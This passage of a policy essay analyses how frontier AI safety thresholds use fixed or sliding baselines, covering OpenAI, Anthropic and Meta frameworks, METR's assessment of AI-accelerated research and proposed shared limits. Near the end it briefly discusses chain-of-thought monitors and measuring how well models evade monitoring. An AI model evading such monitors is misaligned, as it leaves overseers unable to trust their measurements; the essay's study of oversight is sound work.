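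People who run other kinds of alarm take steps to protect their baselines. In *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, software filters out counts that look like an outbreak before they enter the baseline, so that the next outbreak is still compared with healthy weeks. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proposes that a detector stop updating its baseline when its false alarms exceed a limit. However, filtering removes only what the alarm has caught. Rubinstein and colleagues' detector also discarded everything it had flagged, but the slow attack got past it because most of the junk traffic was never flagged.

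A cumulative-change alarm should have two counters. The first counts the points gained since the last full safety assessment, and it should restart when evaluators repeat all their safety tests on the newest model. The second counts the points gained since the starting date, and it should keep running when the first restarts. Evaluators can use the first counter to see when their tests are out of date. The second is for everything that nobody has redone, such as a law, an emergency plan or a school curriculum written with the models of the starting date in mind.

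The evaluator also needs a rule for revised scores. When an index refits all its scores, a model that triggered the alarm can fall back below the limit a month later. If the alarm then lapses, developers have good reason to wait for the next refit before responding. It is safer to base the alarm on the scores available at the time, start the response, and cancel it only if new tests of the same model show that the gain was an error.

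## Thresholds with fixed baselines, proposed and adopted

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework each commit the developer to extra tests or stronger safeguards once a model passes some threshold. These thresholds can catch cumulative change only if the baseline for comparison stays fixed.

| Threshold | Comparison point | Does it move? |
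|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons (2025) | what a novice can do with the tools of 2021 | no |
| OpenAI, AI research (2025) | OpenAI's researchers and rate of progress in 2024 | no |
| Meta, catastrophic attacks (2025) | what attackers can do without Meta's model | yes, as other models come out |
| Anthropic, retesting (2024) | the last model that had a full assessment | yes, after each full assessment |
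| Anthropic, faster research (July 2026) | the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | no, but somebody has to date it |

### OpenAI's two base years

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so the baseline is search engines and textbooks. Suppose 2% of novices could carry out a dangerous procedure with those tools, and each new model adds 1 percentage point. With the tenth model, 12% could do it, which is six times the baseline but only 1 point more than with the ninth.

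For AI research, the base year is 2024. One sign of the top level, "Critical", is that an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If research got 50% faster every year, it would pass five times its 2024 speed in the fourth year, though a comparison with the previous year would never show more than a factor of 1.5.

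The 2021 baseline is getting harder to measure because a trial needs a control group that works without AI, and search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI for a few hours, and a biology trial can take weeks. OpenAI could reuse control groups from old trials, as long as the tasks stay the same.

### Risk compared with models already available

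In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If attackers can already carry out the same attack with a rival's model, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to existing risk.

OpenAI has a marginal-risk clause too, but it applies to safeguards. The level at which OpenAI calls a model dangerous stays fixed. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements. It has to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

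Small marginal risks can add up to a large one. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success with 2021 tools, and every developer follows the rule that a new model may raise the chance to at most 1.1 times what it is with the best model already available. If each release raises it by the full amount allowed, the chance is 2.6% after ten releases, 6.7% after twenty and 17% after thirty, even though nobody has broken the rule. Two companies that keep overtaking each other can reach that level without either releasing a model much riskier than its rival's.

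The argument for the marginal comparison is that a developer deciding whether to release a model controls only the difference that model makes. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the attack, and 10 would succeed with 2021 tools, 50 with a model that anyone can download, and 52 with the new one. Withholding the new model prevents two successful attacks, not the 42 that a comparison with 2021 tools would suggest. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its clause, saying that another company's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk.

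That is sound for a single release when nobody can withdraw the existing model. It is weaker when the rival's model runs only on the rival's own servers, because the rival can still withdraw it or add safeguards. It also doesn't apply to a government, which can set a rule for all developers at once and so can influence all 42 attacks. People planning vaccine stocks need the full figure of 52. The marginal figure suits the release decision but almost nothing else, so a developer who publishes only that figure leaves out what other people need.

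### Anthropic's two kinds of trigger

Under the October 2024 version of its RSP, Anthropic fully assessed a model if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, the first condition is met about every five months.

This comparison point moves, but that does little harm because it only decided when to test. Anthropic compared the test results with fixed capability thresholds. Small steps still added up, because each new model was compared with the last *assessed* model, not the last released one. The counter restarts when evaluators repeat their tests.

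In the same version, Anthropic set a fixed baseline for the speed of progress. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024, and counted two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold, as a dramatic acceleration.

The version in force since July 2026 uses a different reference. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

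The word "fastest" makes a large difference to the threshold. On the public ECI, used here as a stand-in, frontier progress ran at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after it, when reasoning models arrived. A threshold of twice the older rate would be 16.6 points a year, and progress in 2025 would have come within about a point of it, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. A threshold of twice the newer rate would be 31 points a year.

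The baseline is fixed only if somebody writes down when AI began to contribute much. Suppose the threshold is double the baseline, and progress ran at 14 points a year until October 2025 and 26 afterwards. A reviewer who dates AI's contribution from October 2025 gets a threshold of 28 points a year, while one who dates it from late 2026 uses the faster rate as the baseline and gets 52. The second reviewer may be sincere, because AI's share of the work grew gradually and its earlier contributions look small in hindsight.

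A company can also replace the whole document. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had based important decisions on, and that the new version's fundamental design principle is flexibility. He still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic checks whether progress has changed speed by fitting straight lines to the AECI scores of its own record-setting models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety document published with a model), it fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored 1.0 point above the line,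 or 27 days ahead, which is within the error. It scored lower than Mythos, so it didn't set a record and wasn't included in the comparison of slopes.

That comparison depends heavily on where the bend goes. In the Mythos card, Anthropic tried two places:

| Bend placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

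The second row rests on two models released two months apart. On the same scores, one is below a twofold threshold and the other is far above it. The earlier slope is also uncertain. Both cards use Opus 4.6 as the dividing line, but their fits give slopes of 15.7 and 13.6 points a year, so twice the old speed could mean 31 points a year or 27.

A company that refits its trend line after every release also has a sliding baseline. Including Mythos makes the line steeper, so the next model has to do better to stand out from it.

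Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human research. Todd lists other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A single data point is weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. It may also have increased training compute by an unusual amount (Mythos cost about five times as much to use), which would have brought later gains forward without making the next ones come faster. Results from more models could separate these explanations, and Anthropic had more models by the autumn.

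### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

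The main public evidence is the AECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR thinks either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would make the real acceleration smaller than 1.9, while the second would make 1.4 too low.

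Outsiders could hardly have found this themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An alarm based on released models therefore goes off late by however long the company keeps its best models unreleased.

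It is unclear whether the twofold threshold has been crossed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

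METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the assessment team, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

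Cotra is probably right. The first condition covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, and the second requires only a plausible link to AI, so neither needs proof. But the AECI can't settle whether a doubling has occurred, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could say "not yet" in August and "imminently" in November without any measurement having clearly changed. Requiring the company to respond once the *upper* end of the interval passed two would at least make uncertainty a reason for caution.

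This threshold covers a case that Anthropic had overlooked, in which AI substantially accelerates research before it can do the research entirely by itself. METR (2026) objected to the omission in its review of the company's February risk report. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

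### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably also contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

As a check, Cotra estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months the figure may be nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally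 report about twelve.

That agreement is weak evidence because estimates of how productivity gains convert into faster progress differ widely. In the Mythos card, Anthropic held that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times. In Tadepalli's formula (labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45), a 3.5-fold gain in labour doubles software progress with no extra compute. A survey answer of 12 times is therefore well past the threshold under Tadepalli's formula but well short of it under Anthropic's conversion.

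Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80%. METR ruled out training compute, which goes into the models themselves, but not research compute, which goes into experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company will want about K times as much compute to test their ideas. If K is 2, the labour term grows by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the compute term by 2^0.45, or 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct share is 55%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) therefore attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

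Some of the interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another was short of ideas and compute but no longer of code. The weak point, as Tadepalli concedes, is the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same. If compute gets more expensive as a company buys more of it, the company will buy less and AI's share will rise. By his figures, that share reaches 80% only if the cost goes up about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute.

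Tadepalli's own account further complicates the split, because it says AI gave Anthropic a reason to add that compute by making experiments easy to write. Without AI, Anthropic might not have added it, in which case AI is also responsible for the 36%. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right if the first measures what would have happened without AI and the second measures how much AI did directly. Anthropic's second condition separates AI from "compute or other inputs", so somebody should say which meaning it uses before the number matters.

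Another objection would attribute most of the speedup to something other than AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but that Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it used to. So the change at Anthropic may be the same one-time gain from training models to reason, a year or more later.

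The one-time gain that nostalgebraist proposes fits both the public scores and METR's lower figure of 1.4 when other developers are included. It also makes the choice of baseline look unlucky, because recent progress would be compared with Anthropic's slow years. But METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning that outsiders lack, and its 80% is about why progress is still fast in the autumn of 2026. A one-time gain should leave Anthropic progressing at a new, steady rate. If the rate keeps rising through 2027, nostalgebraist's explanation will be hard to maintain.

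### Common limits and several measures

In the post that published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki proposed limits that developers would share, unlike the rules described so far, which one company set for itself. Developers would base the limits on loss "and other measurements", and would promise not to pass the first one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

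Unlike most thresholds, this level rule includes a response, so developers would know in advance what they would have to stop and what would let them start again. But the details are still open. Davidmanheim reports that several people at OpenAI soon told critics they weren't making a specific proposal, and Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a developer had kept to a limit.

A fixed limit on loss also gets looser over time, because models can become more capable at the same loss. The open-weight models Ivanov studied gained about 6.9 ECI points a year this way. If frontier models gained as much, a limit kept for two years would allow a gain of about 14 points, roughly the frontier's total gain in a single recent year.

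Kaplan replied for Anthropic that he wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds (Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140). Second, developers can game it. Third, a limit on loss would push developers to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than better base models.

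Kaplan would therefore track overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. The measure of evasion is new among the units and thresholds discussed here, and it is arguably the closest to the danger, because a model that evades monitoring makes the other measurements less trustworthy.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already set out a partly different list in September, which included the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That share is easy to understand, but once it nears 100%, it can't show whether research is going twice as fast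 or twenty times as fast.

Developers who use several measures also need a rule for what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose each of three alarms has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, independently of the others. If any one alarm is enough to require action, developers will catch 99% of real changes but have a 27% chance of a false alarm. If all three must fire, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.1%, but developers will catch only 51% of real changes. A company that doesn't want to stop can always require another alarm to fire before it acts.

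### Unused progress behind a limit

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that limits on finished models don't restrict research. Developers would keep finding better methods without using them in a bigger model. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang. Someone could steal it, or a company could break the limit and catch up very fast.

Suppose the frontier would otherwise gain 15 ECI points a year. Developers hold at a limit for twelve months, then drop it and are back on the old trend three months later. The frontier gains almost 19 points in those three months, five times the usual pace, and people who had adjusted to a year without progress have only those three months to respond.

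Larsen and colleagues answer that the limit would still be worth having. It would slow progress while it lasted, and an overhang is a net loss only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. The burst of progress may never come if the limit lasts or developers lift it gradually. Larsen and colleagues also point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem. For example, companies that move compute away from research can move it back. Because Pachocki's limit leaves later training free to improve, it would create a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities.

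That last advantage also creates the limit's main gap. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal as a first standard that people could extend, and would support it much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

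The answer is convincing about the year of delay, if people use the year. In the example, they can build better monitoring during that time while the models don't improve, and Pachocki's milestone at least gives them something definite to build. The answer is less convincing about a limit that collapses before anyone has met the milestone, because the burst would then come without the better monitoring. Stein-Perlman doubts that developers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather cap compute, or make companies wait before they use new models.
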